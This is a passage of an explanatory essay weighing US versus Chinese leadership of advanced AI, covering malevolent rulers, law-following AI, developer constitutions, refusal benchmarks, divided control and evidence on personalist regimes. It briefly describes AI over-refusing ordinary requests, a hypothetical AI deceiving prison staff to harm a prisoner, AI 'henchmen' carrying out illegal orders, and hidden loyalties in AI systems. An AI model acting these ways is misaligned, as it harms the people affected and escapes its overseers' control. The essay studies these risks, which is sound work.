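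The paper acknowledges that war, ideology and political instability may explain the great atrocities better than any dictator's personality. It also notes that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. It calls the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as great-power war, "fairly weak". But it cites Gallagher and Allen (2014), which found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. If that finding is right, a president's personality matters even where Congress and the courts constrain him.

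Their best evidence that character matters may be the people who gained great power in fairly autocratic systems and used it comparatively well. They name Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, among others. Juan Carlos inherited the powers of Francisco Franco, the dictator who had chosen him, and helped to bring back elections. A Spaniard in 1975 who looked only at the constitution would have predicted something much worse, though most who considered Juan Carlos himself would also have misjudged him, because he had spent years in public as Franco's loyal heir.

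In *Risks from malevolent actors*, a career advice page that draws on this research, 80,000 Hours says it "sometimes" recommends working on the problem. It knows of fewer promising ways to help with this problem than with its top priorities.

### Whether secure power would improve a ruler

Davidson sees one reason for hope. People with dark traits often mistreat others to get ahead, but someone who already ruled the world and had more wealth than he could use would gain little by mistreating them. A 2026 essay on LessWrong turns this hope into a general theory. It responds to a shorter essay, written for the same debate, that takes the more common view that one person with obedient AI would treat everybody else terribly.

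The optimist thinks that powerful people are only modestly worse than average and that circumstances made past rulers cruel. Most monarchs, and often their families, risked death if they lost power, so they crushed anyone who might threaten them. They also needed other people's labour and land. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber, but a ruler whose machines produced everything would have no such motive and could make all his subjects rich while giving up almost nothing.

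Other disasters happened because nobody told the ruler the truth. In the late 1950s, a Soviet official assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals to meet that target that he crippled production for years. An honest and very capable AI adviser would prevent such mistakes. The optimist also expects most people to become kinder when they have no rivals to fear and decades or centuries to reflect. The essay puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance that a truly horrible person ends up in control at 1 to 10 per cent. Its author would still prefer that the world delay such AI, and defends one-person control mainly as safer than giving everyone AI that can invent new weapons.

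The pessimist also cites Leopold, who treated Belgians well while his agents terrorised the Congolese, and concludes that abuse grows with the gap in power. Being unnecessary to the ruler doesn't protect people either. The early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, but it took their land. A ruler who meant well could still force a religion or an ideology on everyone. Rulers have always preferred flatterers to honest advisers, and the pessimist points to the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. A ruler with only an agreeable AI for company might gradually come to see other people as less real than himself.

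Readers of the debate added that safety and comfort don't reliably improve people. Many physically secure people still worry constantly about what others think of them, and a ruler with that worry might try to control opinion. One reader imagined giving such an AI to a three-year-old, who would never have to face a difficulty unless he asked for one. There is no particular reason to expect him to grow into a good man.

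Leopold's example seems to support the pessimist, but it also makes judging the person harder to defend, because the same man had different records in the two countries he ruled. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch with a parliament, while in the Congo he answered to almost nobody. The Congo also had rubber, so we can't use his example to separate the effects of unchecked power and greed. The optimist is right that AI might remove the greed. But Althaus and Baumann report that malevolent traits seem fairly stable over a person's life, which counts against expecting a bad ruler to improve with time. The optimist accepts that nobody has ever held power this secure, and that the psychological evidence is therefore indirect.

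The theory also fits poorly with the contest between the United States and China. It predicts that a ruler will improve only once he is safe from rivals, and the optimist agrees that competition for power brings out the worst in people. Yet the only near-equal AI powers the optimist finds fairly plausible are the United States and China, which nuclear weapons would deter from attacking each other. Xi and Trump would then make the early decisions while afraid of each other. Neither man has centuries to become kinder, unless AI can greatly extend his life.

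If the optimist were right, choosing between leaders would also matter less, because most would end up wanting similar things. The optimist doesn't quite believe this, and recommends putting a lot of effort into the 2028 presidential election.

### Judging from a distance

In the invented countries, misjudging the leader by ten points changes A's expected value by 4 points and B's by 9. If B's leader deserved a score of 54 instead of 50, B would be ahead of A from the start. The leader's character therefore matters more in the country with weaker constraints, where outsiders are also likely to know less about what the leader is like.

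Even experts would struggle to measure dark traits. Psychologists mostly assess them with interviews and questionnaires, and Althaus and Baumann point out that a clever person can lie. Much of what researchers know about psychopaths comes from studying prisoners, who got caught, while the most dangerous people have enough self-control to stay out of trouble and every reason to seem kind. Many dictators presented themselves as selfless visionaries, and their publics often believed them. Sincere convictions don't guarantee good behaviour either. Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism long before he took power, so Xi's apparent belief in equality, which the commenter counted in his favour, is only weak evidence of how he would behave with nobody left to restrain him.

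Althaus and Baumann suggest asking people who have worked with the person. This would probably make a comparison between Xi and Trump less fair. Several of Trump's former officials have criticised him in books and interviews, and American reporters have investigated him for decades. Nobody who has served under Xi could safely criticise him from inside China. Because critics have contributed to Trump's public record and censors have edited Xi's, a foreigner who compares the two is likely to think better of Xi than the full facts would justify.

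There is also a good chance of judging the wrong person. Even on Aschenbrenner's fast timetable, superintelligence might not come until 2030. Trump's term will have ended by then, and Xi will be 77, if he is still alive and in office. If A's leader left before the AI arrived, and his successor were worth 50 when deciding alone, A's expected value would rise from 56 to 68. A worse successor would lower it, and in most cases nobody can yet name the successor.

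Judging the person therefore requires predicting whom each system will put in charge next, and even people who know the country well disagree about that. One American in the thread called Trump an accident of a bad voting method and thought ranked ballots would have produced someone most voters considered decent and wise. Another participant answered that the Nazis came to power under proportional representation, and suspected that the deeper causes were cultural. Neither mentioned that advanced AI might change who runs for office. If winning an election or a party struggle also brought command of an obedient superintelligence, the people Althaus and Baumann worry about would want to win even more.

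## The case for trusting neither and limiting whoever is in command

Nobody knows who will lead the United States and China when advanced AI arrives, so some people would rather work on limits that bind any leader. In the example of the invented countries, Country A scored 56 with its own leader and would score 68 with one as good as Country B's. If it kept its own leader but raised the probability that its constraints hold from 0.6 to 0.9, it would score 74. Stronger constraints would raise its score more than the better leader would if they held with any probability above 0.8. A legislature can also start strengthening them years before it knows who will be in office.

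Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States would still need such limits if it won a race with China. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumption of Aschenbrenner and others who favour a race that the first state with superintelligence could defeat any other state's armed forces. The company, project head or security agency in control of the system could then also overpower the rest of the country, and American democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. A race makes this more likely because the builders work fast and in secret and have little time to settle whose orders the AI should refuse. The argument depends on the assumption that superintelligence would bring such a large military advantage. If AI improved armies gradually, rivals could keep up and no faction would get so far ahead, but there would also be much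 less reason to race.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

A president who orders a crime today needs people to commit it. In a 2024 dissent, Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering SEAL Team Six, a unit of navy commandos, to assassinate a political rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, point out that the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, even if the president were immune from prosecution. They could go to prison for obeying. An AI can't be sent to prison, so a team of AI agents trained only for loyalty might well carry out the order.

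*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers train AI agents to serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The paper defines AI agents as systems that do computer work as competently as human experts, and calls those without this limit "AI henchmen". In one of its examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a note that stops his medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, but if an AI ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the law imposes duties only on persons, the AI deceived the staff, and the state is immune.

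O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore give AI agents legal duties without legal rights, and keep them out of sensitive government work until they had demonstrated that they obey the law. Congress could make this a condition of funding for agencies to buy and run them. Courts could set aside the decisions of AI henchmen, and chip makers could build hardware that runs only certified agents.

An AI agent also needs a way to work out what the law is, because if it relied on its own reading, it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. The article considers having the agent predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance of a bribe or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court, and the president can issue legal interpretations that bind everyone in that branch, so a president who couldn't order agents to break the law might reinterpret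 it instead. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan see good arguments that Congress could require agents to reject such an interpretation, but they want the case to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is receptive to broad claims of presidential power. Judges could also gain too much power if one ruling changed the behaviour of every government AI agent at once, so the article suggests panels of randomly chosen judges.

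Law-following AI would work best against a plainly illegal order. It would do much less against executive aggrandizement, whose steps are often lawful. An AI that obeyed Turkish law in 2014 would have had little reason to refuse to work on the statute that gave Erdoğan's justice minister power over judges. In China the party writes the laws and directs the courts, so a law-following AI might stop a rogue general but would hardly stop Xi. Existing laws were also written with human limits in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts that are harmless when people do them become harmful at an AI's speed or scale. A police officer may lawfully watch someone walk down a street, and under the same rule an AI could watch every street in the country.

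### Rules that developers write

Developers can train their models to refuse things that the law allows, and some already publish rules of this kind. In January 2026 Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in *Claude's Constitution* as crucial to the models' training. It instructs Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks (quoted in *Project Almira*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum). The blogger Doug Belshaw reports that the reasoning behind this clause compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful demonstrators. The clause would also cover a government's requests, provided that Anthropic trains the version it sells to governments on the same rules.

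OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the rules as partly a target and does not claim that the models already follow them perfectly. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* explained that, in the February 2025 version, OpenAI's rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those businesses can set limits for their users. A government agency that uses the model therefore can't cancel OpenAI's rules by telling the model to ignore them, but OpenAI can rewrite them.

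Anthropic's promise to bind itself has the same weakness. A participant in the Almira discussion asked who would enforce the clause after a hostile takeover or under a chief executive with different morals. The blogger Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, since Anthropic will need to correct it as it learns. That is probably right for most of the text, but a company could still make the clause on seizing power harder to change than the rest. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* says it is extremely unclear what Claude should do when the people giving it orders have no right to. Thieves who had stolen the model would be an easy case, but after a disputed American election, two people might both claim to be president, and the model would have to decide which one it could lawfully serve.

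Many people also object to a company deciding what an elected government may ask for. The political scientist Andy Hall recalls in *The Dictatorship Eval* that when Amodei drew red lines at mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, called this an attempt to gain a veto over military operations. For this reason, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan prefer to rely mainly on the law. Elected representatives make the law, so an AI that refuses to break it isn't putting a company's ethics above the voters' choices. Rules that go beyond the law are harder to defend on democratic grounds, but only they would hinder a leader who lawfully dismantles checks on their power.

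### Whether models refuse in practice

In March 2026 Hall gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, and had other AI models score the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. But all five models nearly always complied when Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code made its repressive purpose obvious. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social-credit database without questioning what it was for.

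Hall had not yet checked the AI judges against human ones, and developers have since released newer models. *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post on a later run with 20 models, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91 per cent of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. But the ranking matters less than the weakness with code, because officials building a system of repression would naturally divide the work into routine tasks, and an AI can't refuse an order that it doesn't recognise as illegal.

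PowerBench (Martorell et al., October 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese developers. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to weaken someone else, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else for the user. For requests of this last kind, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when the loser was one person to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

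These results don't show that the models would help with most coups, because none of the requests involved harmful or illegal means. A good assistant should help with many of them, such as a bid for a competitor's licence. The models also refused 20.3 per cent of comparison requests that shifted no power, so much of their apparent resistance to power grabs may be general caution. Each model answered only one message per request, and a persistent user might have got further.

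When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse a request to shift power roughly doubled. That could be a useful check in a government where agents pass orders to one another, though Martorell and colleagues note that it also gives agents a reason to pose as humans. Neither experiment gives much reason to prefer one country's models. PowerBench showed no statistically significant difference in refusal rates between models from American and Chinese developers, and on Hall's direct requests the American model Grok was closer to DeepSeek than to Claude.

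Some AI refusals protect rulers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country concerned. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were also less likely to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the plan was to support the government peacefully.

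American models can show a similar deference. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that models refused on average 34 per cent of requests for material critical of restrictive governments, compared with 14 per cent for permissive ones. According to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Trump but not one against Xi.

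Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. They then found that models were also too deferential when people wanted to evade measures like those in Hall's scenarios (Philosophy of Computing, 2026). A model with both faults would help an official build a surveillance system and then refuse to help a dissident escape it. Training a model to refuse more often could make the second fault worse. Developers therefore have to teach it whose power is legitimate, but no company or government is a neutral judge of that.

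### Dividing access and supply

Whoever trains a model can remove its rules, so Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups also recommends dividing control of the AI. Developers should let outsiders audit their models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and should build security that even their senior executives can't bypass. They should share their best capabilities with several independent parties. If Congress and the courts had AI as good as the president's, they could spot a weakness in the constitution as quickly as he could exploit it. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person should control enough of it to stage a coup.

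The value of buying robots from several suppliers depends on how much of the army a plotter needs to control. Suppose that each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of secretly building robots loyal to its own chief executive. With one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole army is disloyal. With four suppliers of equal size who act independently, the chance that at least three-quarters of the army is disloyal falls to about 0.05 per cent, but the chance that at least a quarter is disloyal rises to about 19 per cent. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Buying from several suppliers is therefore a good defence only if the loyal robots would fight the disloyal ones.

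It does not protect against a head of state whose orders every supplier's robots obey. Forethought's limit on how much one person may direct would address that, but it conflicts with both countries' constitutions, which put the American president and the CMC chairman in command of all the armed forces. A workable version might require a second person's consent before robots use force at home.

Wider access is risky because an AI that can design weapons is more dangerous in more hands, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. Forethought proposes sharing AI with several independent bodies and strictly controlling versions without safeguards. This is much narrower access than public release. A court could have an AI that finds loopholes in emergency decrees without one that designs viruses. Separating useful capabilities from dangerous ones works less well for hacking, since an agency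 able to search the president's systems for hidden loyalties could probably also break into them.

A leader might also order the limits removed, and Forethought concedes that a powerful one could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. But it argues that he couldn't remove all of them alone, because a supplier can enforce some contract terms technically and other branches of government can keep their own oversight. Others would be harder to drop once they worked well and people understood the reasons for them. Forethought adds that leaders may never think of seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. This is more true of opportunists than of the malevolent leaders who worry Althaus and Baumann, because malevolent leaders look for opportunities.

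Forethought also argues that even powerful people should want these protections while they don't know who will end up in command. This gives American politicians a practical reason to act, because a Republican who votes to let AI obey the president without limits is giving the same power to the next Democratic president. The Politburo members below Xi have just as much to gain from limits on him, but by Shih's account none of them would dare to propose any. Forethought designed its remedies for democracies, and people who trust neither leader still have to ask which country could adopt such limits in time.

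### A company, a country or a coalition

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) asks who should run the first AGI project if progress is so fast that the project effectively becomes a world government. Whoever runs it would decide what the AI obeys and, by default, would also control its successors.

A private company's AI would probably obey the chief executive or the board. The chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Otherwise, the largest shareholders would hold the power. But a company is also less likely than a government or a coalition to gain that power, because its government can watch it and take it over. A government has more legitimacy than a company and more experience of governing political power, but if it runs the project alone and turns authoritarian, it has no partners inside the project who could stop it, as it would in a coalition.

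Forethought therefore leans towards a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement, like the one that first governed the satellite organisation Intelsat. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. Allocating votes by population would let a country win control by creating vast numbers of digital citizens, while giving every country one vote would give about a hundred small states at least 100 times America's voting power per person.

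The coalition would leave out China and other authoritarian states. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a project that represents 100 million people is a far bigger gain than going from there to all 8 billion. That argument considers only the number of people represented and ignores conflicts of interest, so it won't reassure the billions left out. Forethought would offer them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, but they could rely on promises from a body able to overpower everyone only as far as limits on its power made it keep them.

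A faction could also capture the coalition. Capture by one leader would be less likely than in a single country, but harder to reverse. Outsiders might restrain a single country by threatening war or withholding parts that chip makers need, but a coalition would have more military power and might own the whole chip supply chain. If most of the computers stood on American soil, a president might be able to take control of them without winning a vote. Forethought calls its conclusions weakly held and doesn't claim that they settle which kind of project would be best overall.

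### Whether rivals could hold back

Katzke and Futerman would rather that neither country raced to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p, while racing is worth

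2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

so a country should hold back whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the prize for racing alone. If that prize were 9 instead of 2, p would have to exceed one half, and if it were above 10, a country would race regardless of what it expected its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman think the prize is small because even the winner risks war, an AI it can't control and the end of its own democracy. They would raise p through inspections, and they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That expectation was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because AI companies now use the kind of model they sell to write most of their own code.

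Their model also treats each country as a single player that wants above all to survive, but leaders make the decision. A president or general secretary who expected to command the AI might count unchecked power at home as part of the prize, and rate at 11 an outcome his citizens would rate at 2. Limits on what he could do with a victory would give him less reason to race.

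## What past governments show about leaders, limits and succession

A leader who wants unchecked power at home has more reason to race for superintelligence than one who doesn't, but the difference matters only if leaders can steer their countries. Historians have argued for two centuries about whether they can. Thomas Carlyle believed a few great individuals made history, while Leo Tolstoy believed leaders took credit for events they did not control. The sociologist Max Weber thought individuals could matter a great deal, but only where officials and custom did not constrain them. Researchers have since tested Weber's idea on hundreds of rulers.

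### Leaders who died in office

Comparing a country's economic growth under one leader with its growth under the next doesn't reliably show whether leaders affect growth, because growth also affects who leads. American voters tend to re-elect presidents during booms, and coups are rarer when growth is high. A leader who takes over in a slump and presides over the recovery may have done nothing to cause it.

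Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. A heart attack or plane crash is unrelated to the state of the economy, so it changes the leader at an effectively random time. Of 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since an assassin may be reacting to the country's troubles, and those without enough growth data around the death, which left 57 deaths.

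For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after, ignoring the year of the death itself. Growth varies a lot anyway, so the test was whether it changed more than it normally does in that country. They summarised the answer in a ratio, J, which would be about 1 if leaders made no difference. It came to 1.312. The size of the effect follows from

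θ = σ √((J − 1) / T)

θ is the extra growth from a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about 84 per cent of leaders). The spread of yearly growth in these countries, σ, is about 6 percentage points, and T is the five years on each side of the death. So θ is 6 × √(0.312 / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16 per cent richer than it would be under an average leader. The formula assumes that a leader and his successor are no more alike than two leaders picked at random. If they usually resemble each other, the true effect is larger.

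The statistical evidence for the whole group is moderate. If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would turn up about 6 per cent of the time on one test and 2 per cent on another. But when Jones and Olken reran the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should have.

The effect came from the autocracies, in a pattern that fits Weber. J was 1.621 for the 29 autocrats, which implies a θ of 2.1 points a year, and 1.000 for the 22 democratic leaders, exactly what chance would produce. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong in countries with no political parties and undetectable in countries that had them. Autocrats without a legislature also mattered much more than autocrats with one.

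But this comparison is of limited use for understanding China. Mao's death is one of the study's most dramatic examples of a leader making a difference, even though China was a one-party state and the study detected no such difference in autocracies with parties. Growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. The comparison also depends on only 9 leaders' deaths in countries without parties and 15 in countries with them. And the existence of a party is a poor guide to whether it can stop its leader, since Mao's party could not stop him.

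People who trust the American system can take some reassurance from the 22 deaths of democratic leaders, but growth is a narrow test of a president, who has far more direct command of the armed forces than of the economy. Jones and Olken also looked at armed conflict and found no unusual change after leaders died in any kind of country, but they warn that wars are rare, so 57 deaths might be too few to reveal an effect. Althaus and Baumann cite a finding that more altruistic American presidents used force less often, which suggests that there may be an effect.

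Economic growth rose after some of the deaths and fell after others, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Neither a leader's age nor his years in power predicted whether growth would rise or fall. On this evidence, rulers do not reliably get worse the longer they stay in power, at least at managing an economy.

### Telling good leaders from bad

If leaders differ so much, it should be possible to say which ones were good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to do this for every national leader since 1950, borrowing a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They subtracted the growth of the leader's region in the same years, compared what was left with growth under the country's other leaders, and then shrank the result towards zero to allow for luck. The shrinkage factor is

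ψ = σ_μ² / (σ_μ² + σ_c²(1 − γ) + σ_ε² / T)

Here σ_μ is the spread in leaders' true quality, σ_c is the spread in countries' underlying growth, and σ_ε is the size of random yearly swings. T is the leader's years in office, and γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well other leaders' records reveal the country's underlying growth.

Suppose a leader governs for five years and growth, after those adjustments, is 4 points a year better than expected. Easterly and Pennings estimate that σ_μ is 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in democracies, and that the yearly swings are 5.0 and 2.62 points respectively. With their figures for σ_c and a γ of 0.5, ψ is about 0.26 in an autocracy, so the best estimate of the leader's contribution is only 1 point a year, give or take 2.3. The same record in a democracy gives an estimate of 1.7 points, give or take 1.5. We could therefore be fairly sure that the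 democratic leader was good for growth, but we could not rule out that the autocrat was bad for it.

In the real data, 646 leaders had served at least three years and had complete growth records. Easterly and Pennings could distinguish the contributions of only 44 of them from zero, 26 good and 18 bad. Democratic leaders made up 27 per cent of the 646 but 36 per cent of the 44. *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), the journal version published after they had revised the statistics, concludes more cautiously that autocrats are "not much more likely" than democratic leaders to stand out.

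Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, ranks only 186th, partly because China also grew quickly under most of its other leaders and partly because its growth figures are erratic. The method probably underrates him. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that if a leader changes his country permanently, his successors' records improve too, which makes him look less exceptional. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are among the 18 worst, in part because Europe was growing fast at the time.

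Leaders can matter a great deal even when nobody can tell which ones are good, so these results are consistent with Jones and Olken. But they weaken the case for judging the person. In simulations where Easterly and Pennings knew each leader's true quality, estimating it from average growth produced a typical error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.5 from assuming that all leaders were equally good. So we can infer little about Xi from the fall in Chinese poverty, or about Trump from a strong American economy. A leader's own acts, such as whom he has jailed or dismissed, are better evidence of his character than how his country fared.

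### Personal power, war and repression

Jones and Olken could only sort autocracies by whether they had parties or legislatures. Geddes, Wright and Frantz measured the leader's power more directly in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018). They asked eight questions about each dictatorship in each year from 1946 to 2010. Four concern politics: whether the leader decides who gets high office, created his own party, and picks its executive committee, and whether that committee merely approves what he wants. The other four concern force: whether he personally controls the security services, promotes officers for loyalty, purges officers without a fair trial, and has his own armed guard outside the regular army. A statistical model combines the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

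The score relies on people reading histories and judging things outsiders often can't see, such as whether a committee was a rubber stamp. The series also stops two years before Xi took over the party.

Jessica Weeks used an earlier version of such questions in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) to study who starts international disputes. She divided autocracies by whether other members of the elite could punish the leader and whether those members were civilians or soldiers. Between 1946 and 1999, autocracies whose leaders answered to a civilian elite, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, were no more likely than democracies to start a military dispute. Personalist rulers and military juntas were more likely to start one.

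Weeks argues that a leader who answers to others expects them to remove him if a war goes badly. A personalist ruler has less to fear from defeat. Saddam Hussein lost most of his army's gains and much of his army in Kuwait in 1991, but ruled Iraq for another 12 years. A personalist ruler is also less likely to hear that a war will go badly, since his advisers depend on his favour.

This is some of the most relevant evidence for comparing China with the United States, because it distinguishes one-party states whose leaders answer to the party elite from those whose leaders don't. The record gives little reason to expect more aggression from Beijing than from a democracy if China's leader answers to the party elite, but more reason if he doesn't. However, most of the disputes in such data were threats and minor clashes, and a ruler who is reckless at a border may still be careful with a nuclear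 rival.

*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) found that personalist regimes are also substantially more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Earlier research had found little connection between a country's political system and whether it sought them, but it had mostly compared democracies with autocracies in general, without separating out personalist regimes. Way and Weeks argue that personalist rulers worry more than other leaders about foreigners overthrowing them, and have fewer generals and officials who can object to the cost or the risk.

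A ruler who wants a nuclear weapon may be unable to build one. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) traces how Iraq and Libya both failed, in large part because Saddam and Qaddafi had weakened the institutions they needed to plan and supervise such a complicated project. A personalist ruler might likewise push hard for AI but manage its development badly. That possibility offers less reassurance about China, because its laboratories and ministries are far more capable than Libya's were.

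*Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor, Wright and Xu, 2020) found that dictatorships became more repressive as their leaders concentrated power. It follows changes within countries, so the result doesn't simply reflect some countries always being harsher than others.

Elected leaders show a similar pattern. *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, studies parties that exist mainly to advance their leader's career. Senior figures in an established party have reputations and supporters of their own and expect the party to outlast its leader, so they have both the means and a reason to resist him. Politicians in a leader's personal party owe him their jobs and would probably lose them without him. In the book's data on the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020, leaders with such parties did more to weaken the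 checks on their power, and democracy was more likely to erode under them.

In El Salvador, for example, the party that President Nayib Bukele founded, Nuevas Ideas, won two-thirds of the legislature in 2021. On its first day, the new legislature dismissed the judges of the constitutional court. Their replacements soon ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid, and he won it in 2024. Each vote followed formal legal procedure, and members of his party had little reason to vote against him.

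### The succession dilemma

Even a ruler with nobody to restrain him has to decide whether to name an heir. John Herz (1952) called this dilemma the "crown-prince problem" in a study of how dictatorships pass on power. Ambitious people attach themselves to a named heir, who may soon have enough support to take over early. If the dictator names nobody, some of his lieutenants may act while he is still alive. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that naming an heir gives him a motive to kill the ruler and a fair expectation of getting away with it.

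The heir's insecure position makes matters worse. Suppose he has a 10 per cent chance each year of falling out of favour. If the ruler is likely to live for another 5 years, the heir's chance of inheriting is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59 per cent. If the ruler is likely to live for another 15 years, it is only 21 per cent. An heir who thought a coup had a 40 per cent chance of success, and who ignored the penalty for failing, would wait in the first case and attempt a coup in the second. The ruler can work this out too, and a ruler who distrusts his heir is more likely to remove him, which gives the heir more reason to act soon.

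European monarchies partly solved this problem with primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits. A son is usually much younger than his father, so he can wait for the throne, and his father can't easily replace him. If his yearly risk of losing his place were 1 per cent instead of 10, he would still have a 74 per cent chance of inheriting after 30 years. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested the idea in *Delivering Stability*, using records of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were less likely to be overthrown under primogeniture than where nobles elected the king or the crown passed to a brother.

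*Leader Succession and Civil War*, a later study by the same two researchers, used natural deaths much as Jones and Olken had. A monarch's death substantially raised the risk of civil war, but primogeniture reduced that risk. A succession rule can therefore help keep the peace, as a strong leader does, provided that everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

Few modern dictators can pass power to a son, but they can set written rules for who takes over. In *Countering Coups* (2017), Frantz and Stein found fewer coup attempts in dictatorships with such rules than in those without. They argue that people near the top have less reason to seize power now if they expect an orderly chance at it later. Anne Meng's *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021) found that peaceful handovers in African countries after independence were more likely where the constitution specified a successor.

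Kenya's constitution made the vice-president acting president for 90 days if the president died. In 1976 politicians close to the ageing president, Jomo Kenyatta, campaigned to change that clause so that his vice-president, Daniel arap Moi, would not succeed him. They failed, and when Kenyatta died in 1978, Moi took over without a fight and ruled for 24 years.

It is hard to know how much succession rules contribute to stability. A dictator who already feels safe may name a successor, while one who fears a coup may refuse, so the rules may partly reflect existing stability. They also help only if the ruler accepts them, and the rulers who most need a clear succession have the most reason to fear it. Automatically making the holder of an office the heir is useful to the regime, but it gives the ruler a potential rival.

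The death of a dictator usually changes less than people expect. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. The people around the dead ruler had privileges to protect, and most saw that they would lose them if they fought each other in public. A death also gives protesters less to rally around than a stolen election does.

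A regime that outlives its leader can still change course, as China's did after Mao. Mozambique's ruling party stayed in power after a plane crash killed the country's first president, Samora Machel, in 1986. Under Machel the economy had shrunk by an average of 7.7 per cent a year. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards markets, multi-party elections and peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4 per cent. The survival of so many regimes therefore doesn't show that their leaders were interchangeable.

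A one-party state can drop its good policies as easily as its bad ones, so outsiders who make an agreement with its leader cannot count on his successor to keep it.

### Leaders who stay past their term

Most countries with elected presidents limit how long anyone may serve. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) found 234 occasions in 106 countries, from 2000 to August 2018, when a president's final permitted term was ending. They also found 60 attempts to evade term limits, about two-thirds of which succeeded.

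The essay says that at least a third of the presidents tried to stay in office, but 60 out of 234 is 26 per cent. Six of those 60 attempts were meant to benefit a past or future president, such as Erdoğan, rather than the one in office. The practice is still common, as the essay finds that about half of the leaders outside the strongest democracies tried it.

None of these leaders simply ignored the constitution. A president can jail a journalist and deny that he has violated free speech, but everyone can see when his term is over. So leaders looked for a legal way to stay in office, even where constitutions do little to restrain them. China's government routinely ignores the constitution's promise of free speech, yet it amended the constitution to let Xi stay on as president.

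| Main method | Attempts | Share that succeeded | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 60% | Paul Kagame, Rwanda |
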